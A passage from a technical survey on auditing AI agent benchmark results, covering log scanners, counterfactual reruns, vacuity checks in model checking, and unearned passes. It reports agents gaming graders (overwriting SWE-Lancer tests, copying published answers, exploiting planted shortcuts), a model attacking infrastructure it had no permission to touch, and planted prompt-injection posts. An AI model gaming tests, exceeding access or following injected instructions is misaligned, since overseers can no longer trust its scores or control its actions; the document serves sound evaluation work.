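| CORE-Bench, broken instruction | 63% | 28% |
| CORE-Bench, failed tool call | 90% | 84% |
| SciCode, failed tool call | 98% | 100% |

Nearly all failed SciCode runs contain a failed tool call, but so does every passed run, counting a run as passed if the agent solved any part of the task. Agents usually recover from these errors, so the errors explain little by themselves. A developer who read only the failed runs might well blame the tools.

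Environmental barriers seem to explain the failures better, especially on AssistantBench. But the AssistantBench figure partly reflects how the label is defined. The rubric applies it only to runs that ended without a final answer, which can hardly pass, so the CORE-Bench comparison is more informative.

The logs also showed that agents had conflicting instructions for when they could not find the information. The AssistantBench instructions were to return a blank, but the scaffold's were to return an answer and mark it as unsuccessful. Some models therefore returned an explanation of why they had no answer, and the grader treated the explanation as an answer. This lowered the score even though the models had roughly followed both sets of instructions.

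To check the labels, Kapoor and colleagues read 31 to 49 flagged logs for each of three rubrics, one of them on τ-Bench Airline. They agreed with 87% to 100% of the flags. They did not measure recall, which would have required reading long, unflagged logs to find missed cases.

### How good automated scanners are

In *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026) wrote scanners, which are prompts that make a language model look for one kind of flaw in a log, and measured both their precision and recall. The scanners covered four flaws. Tool failures and ambiguous answer formats can make a capable agent fail, while access to the correct answer and easily guessed answers can let an agent pass when it shouldn't.

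Scanners and human reviewers graded each log from 0 (no evidence of the flaw) to 3 (a clear flaw that changed the result), and a grade of 2 or more counted as a flag. Mohl and colleagues developed the scanners on one set of logs and tested them on another, which came from three benchmarks new to the scanners (KernelBench, Tau2 and CVE-Bench) and from unused tasks in CORE-Bench and SWE-Bench-Verified, a test of fixing software bugs.

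Because flaws are rare, the reviewers read a high proportion of flagged logs. Mohl and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each log by the number of similar logs it represented. The weighting can change the results substantially. On answer formats, the GPT-5.4 scanner caught 14 of the 20 flawed logs the reviewers found, but the six it missed represented so many unread logs that its estimated recall is only 0.25.

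| Flaw | GPT-5.4 precision | GPT-5.4 recall | Sonnet 4.6 precision | Sonnet 4.6 recall | Flawed logs found by reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the answer | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.42 | 62 |
| Ambiguous answer format | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.45 | 20 |
| Guessable answer | 0.62 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.44 | 19 |
| Tool failure | 0.16 | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 10 |

The scanners are weakest on tool failure and answer formats, the two flaws that make capable agents fail. About five in six of GPT-5.4's flags for tool failure were false alarms. Counting a log as flagged if either model flagged it raises recall on answer formats to 0.61, with a precision of 0.30. These figures are all uncertain, especially those for tool failure, which are based on ten flawed logs. The reviewers could also see the scanners' output while grading, which may have increased their agreement with the scanners.

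Mohl and colleagues report precision and recall for each flaw but not for each benchmark, where they had few checked logs. They did see large differences between benchmarks, often because a scanner misunderstood what the test was for:

- CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software packages uninstalled, since setting them up is part of the task. GPT-5.4 often reported this as a tool failure, and Sonnet 4.6 did not.
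- Tau2, a successor to τ-Bench, consists of conversations. GPT-5.4 treated ordinary remarks by the customer, such as which order contained a tablet, as leaked answers.
- CVE-Bench asks agents to break into websites and obtain information they should not have. Both scanners flagged almost every log for access to the answer.

Other flags were correct and useful. One CORE-Bench task requires the colour of a line in a graph and accepts "blue" but not "light blue". On SWE-Bench-Verified, some models fixed the bug as described but failed because hidden tests required a directory name or behaviour missing from the task description. A developer can use scanners to decide which logs to read first, but somebody still has to read them.

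### How many logs to read

Reading logs without finding a flaw is reassuring only if the developer has read enough of them. Mohl and colleagues calculate how many logs a developer must read to rule out, with 95% confidence, a flaw that affects 5% of them.

Suppose that the flaw does affect 5% of logs, and that a reader notices it in a share s of the logs where it occurs. Each log then has a probability of 0.05 × s of producing a finding. The probability that n logs produce none is (1 − 0.05 × s)ⁿ, and the developer needs enough logs to bring this down to 5%:

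(1 − 0.05 × s)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Reader | Share of flaws noticed (s) | Logs needed (n) |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect reader | 100% | 59 |
| Human, as assumed | 80% | 74 |
| Scanner, as assumed | 50% | 119 |
| Scanner with GPT-5.4's recall on answer formats | 25% | 239 |

Mohl and colleagues round the two middle results to about 75 and 120. The last row applies the same formula to their measured recall and shows that 120 logs are too few for a weak scanner.

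The formula assumes somebody checks every flag, so that false alarms don't count as findings. It also assumes the logs are independent. Seventy-five logs that cover only five tasks are weak evidence about the rest of a benchmark, because a fault such as an ambiguous instruction usually affects every attempt at the same task. Even a flaw rate just under 5% could spoil up to 25 tasks in a benchmark of 500.

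### Rerunning with one change

A log and a counterexample each record a single run, but a counterexample comes with exact rules. In the controller example, C1 to C3 determine everything that follows if ready becomes true at step 2, so the engineer can work out on paper whether that change would prevent the failure. Nobody has such rules for a language model and the websites, files and customers it deals with, so the developer has to make the change and run the agent again.

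For most of the causes in this section, the change is to the test rather than to a step in the run:

- Grading error: correct the grader and grade the saved answer again, which doesn't require running the agent.
- Ambiguous format: state the required format and rerun.
- Broken tool: repair it and rerun. In one cybersecurity evaluation that Kirgis and colleagues cite, installing missing software packages raised performance by 10%.
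- Refusal: change the prompt, for example to explain that the work is authorised, and rerun.

If none of these helps, a lack of ability becomes the most likely explanation. Making one change at a time shows how much each one affects the score. On CORE-Bench, the tasks, the grader and the scaffold all changed, so it's unclear how much each contributed to the rise in Opus 4.5's score.

Finding the step at which an agent went wrong is harder. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, points out that an agent usually decides on a harmful action at an earlier step than the one that carries it out. For example, it may issue a wrong refund at step 40 because it misread the policy at step 12. Language models are poor at finding such steps by reading the log. Shah puts the best accuracy at about 14% on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs. Even a label that looks correct may point to a mistake that made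 no difference to the outcome. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge this about their own labels. An agent that avoided the error they identified might still have failed later, and they lacked the resources for the saved states and reruns needed to find out.

*CausalFlow* (2026) uses Halpern and Pearl's account of causes, which also underlies IBM's red dots. It has a language model propose several corrections to one step, reruns everything after that step, and holds the step responsible if at least one correction turns failure into success. The weakness of this rule is that a step can meet it by luck. If an agent succeeds in one rerun out of five whatever the correction, three useless corrections would produce at least one success 49% of the time.

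Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, remove the effect of luck with a placebo. Their agents do office work for a simulated online shop, such as refunds and product recalls. A second model, the diagnoser, reads the log of a failed run and chooses one step and one replacement action. The procedure then has four stages:

1. Restore the shop to its exact state before the chosen step, by repeating the earlier actions and checking that every result is identical.
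2. Carry out the replacement action and let the original agent continue, five times.
3. Restore the same state, carry out the agent's original action instead, and let it continue another five times.
4. Subtract the second success rate from the first.

If the agent succeeds four times out of five with the replacement and once out of five without it, the diagnosis scores 80 − 20 = 60 points. The best of 13 diagnosers scored 51.3 points on 62 failed runs, which averaged 66 steps. The differences between the models were too small to rank them reliably. When a strong model had to intervene at the last step, its score fell by 17.1 points, which fits Shah's observation. There were five runs that no diagnoser could repair.

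A high score means that the replacement works, but the original mistake may be at a different step. For example, a well-chosen action at step 50 may rescue a run that went wrong at step 12. Knowing about step 12 is probably more useful to a developer who wants to prevent the next failure.

A rerun may also fail to reproduce the original run if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, saved 24 states of a test environment in which tools fail at random, and replayed each with a fixed script in place of a model. Copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run in nine of the 24 states when tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved states had left out the position in the sequence of random numbers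 that decided which tool calls failed. Once Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that as well, all 24 matched. The final grade was the same throughout, so a developer who compared only grades would have missed the problem.

The developer also needs to choose carefully what to change. If an agent deleted a file by mistake, removing the mistake from the conversation does not restore the file, so the rerun tests a situation that could never have occurred. The apparent source of a statement can also matter. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment that presented the same false claim, word for word, either as the model's own reasoning or as a message from elsewhere. The relabelling alone raised the rate at which models corrected the claim by 23 to 93 percentage points.

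One recommendation is to rerun the unchanged history first and report how closely the result matches the original. An exact match may be impossible with a model that runs on a provider's servers. In that case, the developer has to run the unchanged and changed versions many times and compare how often each succeeds.

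## Checking that a passed property was really tested

A property that begins with "whenever" passes on any system where the condition after "whenever" never occurs. In logic, "if x, then y" counts as true when x is false, so the model checker finds no failure. Hardware engineers call this antecedent failure, because the antecedent (the part after "if") never holds. Similarly, an AI agent can pass a safety test by doing nothing.

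Suppose an engineer switched off the controller's request line while setting up a test and forgot to switch it back on. The model then has a fourth rule:

- C4: req is always false.

P2 failed before and now passes, but the controller has not improved. Without requests, p never comes on, so there is never anything to acknowledge. The engineer can expose the problem by checking "whenever p, then false", which holds only if p never comes on. This check also passes, though it should fail on a working controller.

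### Replacing parts of the property

Antecedent failure is the simplest kind of vacuous pass. More generally, a pass is vacuous if at least one part of the property does not affect the result, meaning that the property would still pass with anything else in that part's place.

A tool can't try every possible replacement, but it usually needs only the one that makes the property hardest to satisfy. Ben-David and Kupferman, in *A Framework for Ranking Vacuity Results*, write the changed property as

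φ[ψ ← ⊥]

where φ is the property, ψ is the part, and ⊥ is the hardest value for that part. If ψ is inside an even number of negations, ⊥ is false, and if the number is odd, ⊥ is true. "If x, then y" means the same as "not x, or y", so x is inside one negation and y is inside none. A tool therefore replaces a condition with true and a response with false.

The algorithm has three steps:

1. Check φ. Continue only if it passes.
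2. For each part ψ, form φ[ψ ← ⊥] and check that as well.
3. If any of these changed properties passes, report that φ passed vacuously and name the part.

Testing each part takes one more run of the model checker. Only the smallest parts need testing, because a property that still passes when a large part is replaced also passes when any piece inside that part is replaced. P2 therefore needs four extra runs, one for p and one for each of the three moments at which a may come on.

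Here are the results for two versions of the controller that both pass P2. The first has the assumption that the receiver is never unready for more than two steps in a row. The second has C4 instead.

| Part of P2 | Replaced by | With the receiver assumption | With C4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| p | true | Fails when no request arrives | Fails, since a never comes on |
| a now | false | Fails when the acknowledgement is immediate | Passes |
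| a one step later | false | Fails when the acknowledgement takes one more step | Passes |
| a two steps later | false | Fails when the acknowledgement takes two more steps | Passes |

Every part of P2 matters in the first version. In the second, the entire response could be missing and P2 would still pass.

*Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) describes how the same idea works in reverse for a fail. A part is irrelevant to a failure if the property still fails with the easiest value in that part's place. For example, if an engineer joined P1 and P2 into one property, it would fail on the original controller even with P1 replaced by true, so the engineer could ignore the P1 half.

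### Witnesses

When a changed property fails, the model checker returns a counterexample to it. The original property holds in every run, so it holds in this one too, and the trace shows a case where the replaced part made the difference. That makes it a witness. The last row of the table, with the receiver assumption, gives this one:

| Step | req | ready | p | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | false | false |
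| 1 | false | false | true | false |
| 2 | false | false | true | false |
| 3 | false | true | true | true |

An engineer can inspect a witness after a pass, much as they would a counterexample after a fail, and producing it requires no work beyond the vacuity check. In this witness, the request arrives at step 0, and the controller acknowledges it at step 3, the last step that P2 allows. If no further request follows, the trace exercises all four parts of P2. The property requires an acknowledgement within two steps of every step at which p is on. The acknowledgement comes two steps after step 1, one step after step 2, and at step 3 itself. Step 0 exercises the condition that p is on, because p is off there and no acknowledgement comes within two steps.

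C4 prevents p from ever being on, so no run can test P2's response. An engineer without a vacuity checker can search directly for a step at which p is on. SymbiYosys, for instance, has a "cover" mode that searches for a run in which a given event happens.

A witness shows that a property was tested, but the test may have been an easy one. P1 ("whenever a, then p") passes on the original controller, with a witness in which a request arrives and the receiver is ready at the next step. But P1 does little more than repeat C3, which defines a as "p and ready". In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman distinguish vacuity checks, which change the property, from coverage checks, which change the system. If the changed system still passes, the property does not cover the part that changed. P1 would still pass if an engineer replaced C2 with any other rule, so P1 does not cover C2.

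### Experience at IBM and Intel

Beer, Ben-David and two colleagues at IBM's research laboratory in Haifa published the first formal treatment of vacuity in 1997 and a fuller version in 2001. Gurfinkel and Chechik quote them as saying that typically 20% of properties passed vacuously in the first verification runs on a new hardware design. They also said that vacuous passes "always point to a real problem" in the design, the property or the environment (the assumptions about the inputs).

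One in five is a lot, given that engineers would otherwise have accepted these passes. But the figure is a rule of thumb from one laboratory, and it describes first runs, when mistakes like C4 are most likely.

The word "always" also needs care, because the IBM method did not test every part of a property. It handled a limited class of properties and left out parts whose vacuity the researchers thought uninteresting. *Vacuity detection in temporal model checking* (Kupferman and Vardi, 2003) removed both restrictions. Its method tests whether each part affects the result, and it covers CTL*, a much richer language that can express what must happen in all runs and what is possible in at least one. It can therefore find vacuous passes that the IBM method would miss, but IBM's experience is not evidence that those additional passes matter.

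In 2003, Armoni and colleagues at Intel worked on a different problem. A signal can appear in a property more than once, and making it true can make the property harder to satisfy in one place and easier in another. Gurfinkel and Chechik give the example "whenever p, then p at the next step". Replacing both mentions of p with true, or both with false, leaves a property that always holds, so neither value makes the property hardest to satisfy.

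The earlier definition dealt with this by allowing any expression in the property language as a replacement, which makes the answer depend on irrelevant details of the model. Suppose a system's only signal, p, is always on. Every expression then has the same value at every step, so every replacement passes and the pass counts as vacuous. If the model also has an unrelated signal that switches on and off, replacing p with that signal makes the property fail, so the pass no longer counts as vacuous.

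Armoni and colleagues instead let the replacement take any value at each step, regardless of which signals the system has. A part is irrelevant only if the property still holds for every possible sequence of values. The pass in the example is not vacuous under this stricter definition, with or without the extra signal. For properties about single runs, like P1 and P2, the check is in the same complexity class as model checking.

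Gurfinkel and Chechik found that the Intel definition has the same weakness in languages like CTL*, and proposed another that avoids it. Detecting vacuity by their definition can take exponential time or worse, but for several practically useful classes of property it is no harder than model checking. These differences matter little when a property mentions each part only once, because simply replacing a part with true or false is then correct.

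Vacuity detection is now part of most industrial model-checking tools, according to Chockler, Guha and Kupferman, in *Timed vacuity*.

### Vacuous passes that engineers don't mind

Some vacuous passes are harmless. Ben-David and Kupferman describe an example from Chechik and colleagues, a traffic light with the property "whenever a car approaches, the light eventually turns green". Many lights turn green periodically whether or not a car is waiting. For such a light, the property still passes when "a car approaches" is replaced with true, which gives "always, eventually green". The pass therefore counts as vacuous under the general definition, even though the light works correctly.

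Ben-David and Kupferman say that engineers often apply a standard set of properties to many systems. This is their answer to the objection that the property is too weak for this light and the engineer should have written the stronger one. A set for traffic lights has to include the version with the car because other lights wait for a car.

The controller can produce a harmless case too. Suppose the receiver is never unready for two steps in a row. Every acknowledgement then comes immediately or one step later, so P2 passes and its third chance, "a two steps later", makes no difference. The engineer learns that the controller beats its deadline, which may be worth knowing but is no reason to change anything.

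Too many reports of this sort can lead engineers to ignore vacuity checks. According to Ben-David and Kupferman, some tools therefore report only particular kinds of vacuity. Researchers have proposed at least three ways to narrow down the reports.

Chechik and colleagues would report a pass as vacuous only if the environment alone guarantees it. This test catches C4, which is an assumption about an input. But if a mistake in C3 kept `a` off permanently, P1 would pass vacuously because of the design, and the test would miss it. Ben-David and Kupferman also object that some real vacuities don't meet the condition.

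In *Vacuity in practice*, Ben-David, Copty and colleagues (2015) extend antecedent failure to conditions that unfold over several steps. An example would be "if a request arrives and the receiver is then unready for two steps, acknowledge at the third". If the receiver is never unready for two steps in a row, the condition often begins but never completes, so the response goes untested. They call this temporal antecedent failure.

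Model checkers often translate a property into an automaton, a small state machine that follows the property through a run. Ben-David and colleagues get the vacuity information from this automaton and also explain why the pass was vacuous. They report that the two steps together add negligible running time. In their experience, this type of vacuity always indicates a problem in the model, the environment or the property.

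As in 1997, this "always" is a report of experience. Ben-David and Kupferman point out that neither the original IBM work nor an earlier study of temporal antecedent failure tried to justify its choice formally or show that it catches everything that matters. Ben-David is an author of all these papers, so this is partly self-criticism. Still, the test seems a good default because it catches C4, doesn't report the traffic light, and takes almost no extra computation.

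### Ranking the reports

Ben-David and Kupferman prefer to keep all the reports and rank the most alarming first. They base the ranking on how likely each changed property that passed would be to hold in a random run, in which every signal is on with probability ½ at every step. If a property would almost never hold by chance, its report ranks high, because something unusual about the system must be making it hold.

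In the property "every request is eventually followed by a ready signal", replacing the response with false gives "there is never a request". This holds in a random run of n steps with probability (½)ⁿ, which tends to 0. Replacing the condition with true gives "always, eventually ready", which has probability 1. The less probable result ranks higher, so a report that requests never occur ranks far above a report that the ready signal keeps recurring. Most engineers would probably agree with that order.

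Calculating these probabilities exactly is PSPACE-complete, which in practice means that it can take exponential time. Ben-David and Kupferman therefore suggest an estimate that works through the property piece by piece:

- A signal has probability ½.
- For "not x", subtract the probability of x from 1.
- For "x and y", multiply the two probabilities.
- "Next x" has the same probability as x.
- "Eventually x" has probability 0 if x has probability 0, and otherwise 1.
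- "Always x" has probability 1 if x has probability 1, and otherwise 0.

Multiplying the probabilities treats x and y as independent, which can give the wrong answer. For example, "p or not p" is always true, but its estimated probability is ¾, so "always (p or not p)" gets a probability of 0 instead of 1. Ben-David and Kupferman welcome such errors because a property containing a statement like this needs attention anyway. They say that errors that rank a real problem too low are possible but rare.

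The basic ranking is less helpful for deadlines. Ben-David and Kupferman prove that every property of the form "always x" has probability 0 or 1. For P2, "p never comes on" and "whenever p, then a now or at the next step" both have probability 0, so they get the same rank, even though the first reveals C4 and the second only shows that the controller is faster than it needs to be. Ben-David and Kupferman propose a refinement for properties of this form. They defend the ranking as a whole mainly by arguing that it matches intuition and agrees with the earlier approaches.

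### Finding the source of a vacuous pass

A vacuity report shows which part of the property did not affect the verdict. The fault may be in the assumptions, the property or the design, and the following checks help engineers determine which.

1. **Look for any run at all.** If the assumptions contradict one another, the model has no runs and every property passes, even "always false". Adding "a request arrives at step 0" to C4 would have this effect. In that case, none of the results from the model mean anything until the engineer has removed the contradiction.

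2. **Check the property without the system.** Fisman, Kupferman and colleagues, in *A Framework for Inherent Vacuity*, study properties that pass vacuously in every system that satisfies them. One of their examples is "whenever busy, eventually grant, and whenever not busy, eventually grant". The value of busy is irrelevant, and the property could simply be "always, eventually grant". They prove that a property has this defect exactly when it is equivalent to one of its own changed versions, so a tool can find it without a model. For properties like P2 this is no harder than checking whether any system could satisfy the property, and engineers can do it before a design exists.

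3. **Remove the assumptions one at a time and look for a witness again.** Without C4, a run with a request appears immediately, which identifies C4 as the cause. An unsat core can point to the responsible assumption without this trial and error.

4. **If there is still no witness, inspect the design.** Suppose somebody typed C2 as "the next p is req and p". Since p starts false, it stays false for ever, and P2 passes vacuously however many requests arrive.

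5. **If the condition does occur and only part of the response is unused,** the property is probably looser than it needs to be. The engineer can tighten it or leave it alone.

After finding the source, the engineer has to decide whether C4 is correct. It might be, for instance if one version of the product leaves the request line unconnected. P2 is then irrelevant to that version, and the engineer can accept the pass. If C4 is a leftover, the vacuous pass was hiding a real counterexample. Removing C4 makes P2 fail as it originally did, and the engineer then has to choose between the remedies for a fail.

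Contradictory assumptions are a particular danger in program verification, where they can build up across many functions. A function's contract has a precondition, which callers must satisfy, and a postcondition, which must then hold when the function returns. If the precondition requires x to be both above 10 and below 5, the verifier can prove any postcondition.

Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, has an option to report assertions it proved from contradictory assumptions. Frama-C, a set of tools for analysing C programs, offers "smoke tests", which try to prove "false" from the assumptions and raise a warning if they succeed. A smoke test that raises no warning does not rule out a contradiction, because the solver may have run out of time before finding one.

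### Properties and repairs written by language models

Language models can write properties, assumptions and contracts as well as code. Often, a program sends the verifier's verdict back to the model, which revises its work until the check passes. If the verdict is the only feedback, a vacuous pass ends the revisions just as a real one does.

Imagine a language model that has to make P2 pass on the original controller. Here are four edits that would do it, each a single line, with the results of three checks:

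| Edit | Does p ever come on? | Is the property vacuous in every system? | Does the general check report a vacuous pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change C3 to "a is p" | Yes | No | Yes |
| Assume that the receiver is never unready for more than two steps in a row | Yes | No | No |
| Add C4 | No | No | Yes |
| Change P2 to "whenever p, then a or not a" | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first edit makes the design meet the deadline, yet the general check reports it. Changing C3 makes every acknowledgement immediate, so the two later chances in P2 make no difference. A developer who rejected every edit the general check reported would therefore reject a genuine repair.

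The two narrower checks do better here. One looks for a run in which p comes on, and it exposes C4. The other checks the property without the system, and it exposes "a or not a", which is true of every system. Neither check flags the first two edits. It makes sense to run both automatically on anything a language model writes, and to reject the work if either finds a problem.

These checks don't show whether the assumption about the receiver is true, since a false assumption can also produce a pass with good witnesses. A property like P1, which passes because it repeats a rule of the design, would also get through the checks. A language model that writes properties by reading the code could easily produce more properties like P1. Somebody has to compare the assumptions with the real environment and the properties with the original requirements. This is easier if the language model must list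 every assumption it added and every property it changed.

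## Checking that a passed AI evaluation was earned

An airline's AI booking agent can pass a test about a non-refundable ticket by leaving the ticket alone. It gets the same pass whether it read the policy and turned the customer down or read nothing at all. A coding agent that finds the answer key also gets an unearned pass, as does an agent in a safety test where it never had a chance to do harm.

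Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a sound test:

- Task validity: an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability in question.
- Outcome validity: the grader reports success if and only if the agent completed the task.

The Agentic Benchmark Checklist is based on these conditions. Of the ten popular benchmarks it was applied to, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in what they reported. AI companies were using these benchmarks in 2024 and early 2025, and the maintainers may have fixed some of them since.

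A developer can look for unearned passes in four ways:

1. Run an agent that does nothing.
2. Run an agent that guesses.
3. Remove a suspected shortcut and run the real agent again.
4. In a safety test, confirm from the log that the agent had an opportunity to misbehave.

### An agent that does nothing

τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service test with 50 tasks, includes requests that the agent should refuse. The grader passes these tasks if the booking database is the same at the end as at the start. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent that returned only empty responses passed 38% of the tasks, or 19 of the 50. An agent built on OpenAI's GPT-4o passed 35%.

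An agent may still earn its pass on one of these 19 tasks, because a good agent also leaves the database unchanged, and an agent that gives in to the customer fails. But the score combines these tasks with ones that require action. Suppose an agent passes all 19 impossible tasks and six of the other 31. Its score is 50%, but it passes only 19% of the tasks that an idle agent fails.

Reporting the two groups separately would reveal this. A better fix would be to pair each impossible request with a similar one that the policy allows, and count a pass only if the agent handles both correctly. An idle agent would then score zero on the pairs.

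Graders can also pass an agent that does nothing. WebArena, which tests how well agents use websites, includes some questions that have no answer, and its AI grader accepted an empty reply to them.

### An agent that guesses

Suppose a guess is right with probability g. If an agent knows the answer to a share r of the questions and guesses the rest, its expected score s is

s = r + (1 − r)g

which gives

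r = (s − g) / (1 − g)

With four options per question, g is 0.25, so a score of 40% means that the agent knew only 20% of the answers. (The formula assumes blind guessing. An agent that can rule out one option will do better without knowing the answer.)

Repeated attempts greatly change the baseline pass rate. If a task counts as passed when any of five attempts succeeds, blind guessing among four options passes 76% of the time. Under pass^5, which requires all five attempts to succeed, guessing passes about 0.1% of the time.

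When answers are free text, an agent may be able to pass without guessing by listing every possible answer. A few τ-Bench tasks only require the reply to contain specific text from the database, so an agent that printed the whole database would pass them. It would also pass the impossible tasks, which would bring its score on the airline test to 40%.

### Removing a suspected shortcut

Agents that do nothing or guess miss shortcuts that take some skill to find. SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming work, kept its grading tests in a password-protected archive on the agent's file system. Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could list the archive's contents and overwrite them without the password. The agent could replace each test with a check that 1 equals 1 and score 100% without doing any of the work.

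A suspiciously high pass rate is sometimes the first clue that a pass wasn't earned. One task in CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into websites, is to make a website send a request to a forbidden server. Agents passed it consistently in trial runs, but they could contact the server directly because it was on the same network. After the developers closed that route, success rates fell by 10%.

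Another CVE-Bench task involves an attack that extracts information from a database by making it pause whenever a guess is correct. The grader only checked the database's log for the pause command, so an agent could pass by putting the command anywhere in a query, even if the database never paused. This inflated the results by 32.5%.

KernelBench, which tests code for graphics processors, had a less obvious problem. Its grader ran each program on random numbers but never varied the size or memory layout of the data, so it passed programs that would fail under other conditions. This inflated scores by about 31 percentage points. The agent may not have taken a shortcut, and the fix is a more thorough grader.

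### From a shortcut to a misleading score

A benchmark can contain a shortcut that the agent never uses, or that makes no difference to its score. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, therefore look for a chain with three links, which they call expose, exploit and mislead. The benchmark exposes a shortcut, the agent exploits it, and the score then overstates the agent's ability. Their audit method, HackDetect, works on the saved records of a finished run:

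1. Reconstruct the rules of the test: the intended ability, the resources the agent may use, the information it should not see, and the scoring.
2. Search the log for anything that might involve a shortcut, such as a read of a private file or an odd score. This step deliberately collects too much.
3. Give the candidates one at a time to an AI judge, which decides whether each link is present. The judge can read the saved files, but it can't run commands or change the grade.
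4. Check that every event, file and grading record the judge cites exists. A finding that the score misleads must connect the shortcut to a result that received credit.
5. If there is a fair score for the same task without the shortcut, calculate the gap.

One of their examples comes from AutoLab, a benchmark of research and engineering tasks. A sorting network is a fixed sequence of comparisons, each of which swaps two values if they are in the wrong order. The task is to search for a network that sorts 16 values with as few comparisons as possible. The task's metadata identifies a known network with 60 comparisons as the optimum, and its construction is public, so an agent can take the shortcut of submitting it without searching. The agent submitted that network, and its log contains no sign of a search. The grader rewarded the shortcut with the full score of 1.0.

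This answer would satisfy someone who only needed a sorting network. The score is misleading only if you take it as evidence that the agent can search for one.

Other cases break the chain at different places:

| Task | Shortcut | What the agent did | Misleading score? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a sorting network | A published solution | Submitted it | Yes |
| Write a fast database join | The expected results, stored where the agent could read them | Ignored them and wrote a real join | No |
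| Machine-learning tasks used as controls | A readable file of hidden data | Read it but made no use of it in the submission | No |
| Summarise a book chapter | A grader that gave full marks to an invalid submission | Read the chapter and stopped | Yes |

In the last case the agent did not act strategically, so a reviewer looking only for cheating would have missed the problem. The fix also depends on which link is present. For the database join, the developer should move the expected results to where agents can't access them, but can still accept this agent's pass.

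### The size of the gap

Shao and colleagues measure how much a shortcut inflated a score with the gap

G = S_exploit − S_intended

where S_exploit is the score with the shortcut and S_intended is the score on the same task without it. They could calculate G in five cases, with scores on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Case | G |
|---|---|
| The missing chapter summary | 1.00 |
| A loophole in the grading of an EdgeBench task | 0.859 |
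| Hidden targets worked out from the grader's feedback, also on EdgeBench | 0.835 |
| A cause-and-effect task whose variables were already in causal order | 0.621 |
| Science questions answered from the source paper | 0.447 |

In the cause-and-effect task, an agent has to work out from data which variables influence which. The program that generated the data always listed causes before effects. Code that assumed this order scored 0.639, compared with 0.018 without the shortcut. The assumption looked like a reasonable modelling choice, and nobody could have spotted the problem without knowing how the data was generated.

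These five cases show the effect can be large, but they don't establish its typical size. Both EdgeBench figures come from the benchmark's developers, and Shao and colleagues built the cause-and-effect case as a probe. The 0.447 is the difference between the average for answers that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and the average for the rest (0.403). That comparison is weaker evidence than rerunning the same agent with access to the paper blocked.

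The sorting network has no G because no score exists for a search without the published answer. Cutting off the model's internet access might not produce that score, since the model may remember a famous solution from training. A new problem with no published solution would be a better comparison.

### The audit of 2,385 logs

Shao and colleagues ran HackDetect on 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. The highest rate of misleading scores was on Frontier Science, a set of research questions from OpenAI, where they audited only runs that had passed. Of these 494 passes, 331 (67.0%) had a supported finding, mostly because the agent had found the source paper and copied its solution. The rate was similar for the two models tested, 65.0% for GPT-5.5 and 69.7% for Kimi K2.6, which suggests the problem comes from the benchmark.

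AutoLab had nearly the same rate, 24 of 36 tasks, but that figure includes every task with an exposed shortcut, even the database join that the agent wrote honestly. It therefore measures how many tasks need repair, and the share of unearned passes must be lower.

No other benchmark had a rate above 21.7%, and several had no findings. For five of the benchmarks, the audit covered only logs that already looked suspicious, so the results can't be combined into an overall rate of unearned passes.

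The method also makes mistakes. On 53 hand-labelled Frontier Science logs, it caught 29 of 38 copied solutions and wrongly flagged two of 12 genuine ones. On 21 machine-learning logs, its verdicts matched every human label. A developer should read the evidence before rejecting a pass, particularly where copying and original work look alike.

Agents often take shortcuts when they find them. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, and its judges classed 57.1% of runs by seven leading agents as exploiting them. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points. The agents frequently submitted work they had recognised as invalid, so asking for honest work is a poor substitute for removing the shortcuts.

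Developers can also publish an audit with a benchmark's scores, as *OWE-Bench* (2026), an engineering benchmark, does. AI reviewers read every run, and people checked each finding that counted. An attempt to cheat counts only if the agent's commands show its purpose, regardless of what the agent wrote in its reasoning. This rule is sensible because models differ widely in how much of their reasoning they write down.

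### Four explanations for a safe result

Many safety tests check that something did not happen, and an idle agent passes all of those. A model that refuses everything passes them too. When a more useful agent passes, there are four possible explanations:

| Explanation | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The model could not do the harmful thing | Have it do the same thing in a setting where that is allowed |
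| It never met the temptation | Find the point in the log where it could have misbehaved |
| It recognised the test | Remove the signs of a test and run it again |
| It behaved well | Rule out the other three |

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model released that September, describes a test in which agents had to break into computer systems and retrieve a secret string. OpenAI chose the hardest problems and planted another secret string in the surrounding test infrastructure, which the agents had no permission to attack. At the maximum reasoning setting, the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted targets in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never attacked them, and it solved the assigned problem legitimately in 1.3% of runs.

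Astra's result is unlikely to be due to a lack of ability. Reaching the planted string was about as hard as solving some of the benchmark's easier problems, and Astra is the first model that OpenAI rates as "Critical" in cybersecurity, the level for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws without guidance. Sol's attacks also show that an agent could find the planted targets, though they don't show that Astra noticed them in every run.

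A second test gives stronger evidence on that point. The agent had a browsing task but no internet connection, only a simulated message board with posts urging it to do things like disclose private information. Both models found the board in at least 97.5% of runs. Sol engaged with it in 84% and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed them.

The zero would mean much less without the figure for finding the board. Suppose a model misbehaves in none of 100 runs. If every run contained the temptation, the developer can be 95% confident that the model gives in to it less than 3% of the time. If only 20 runs did, that upper limit rises to about 14%. A developer should therefore report how many runs contained the temptation and calculate the failure rate from those runs alone.

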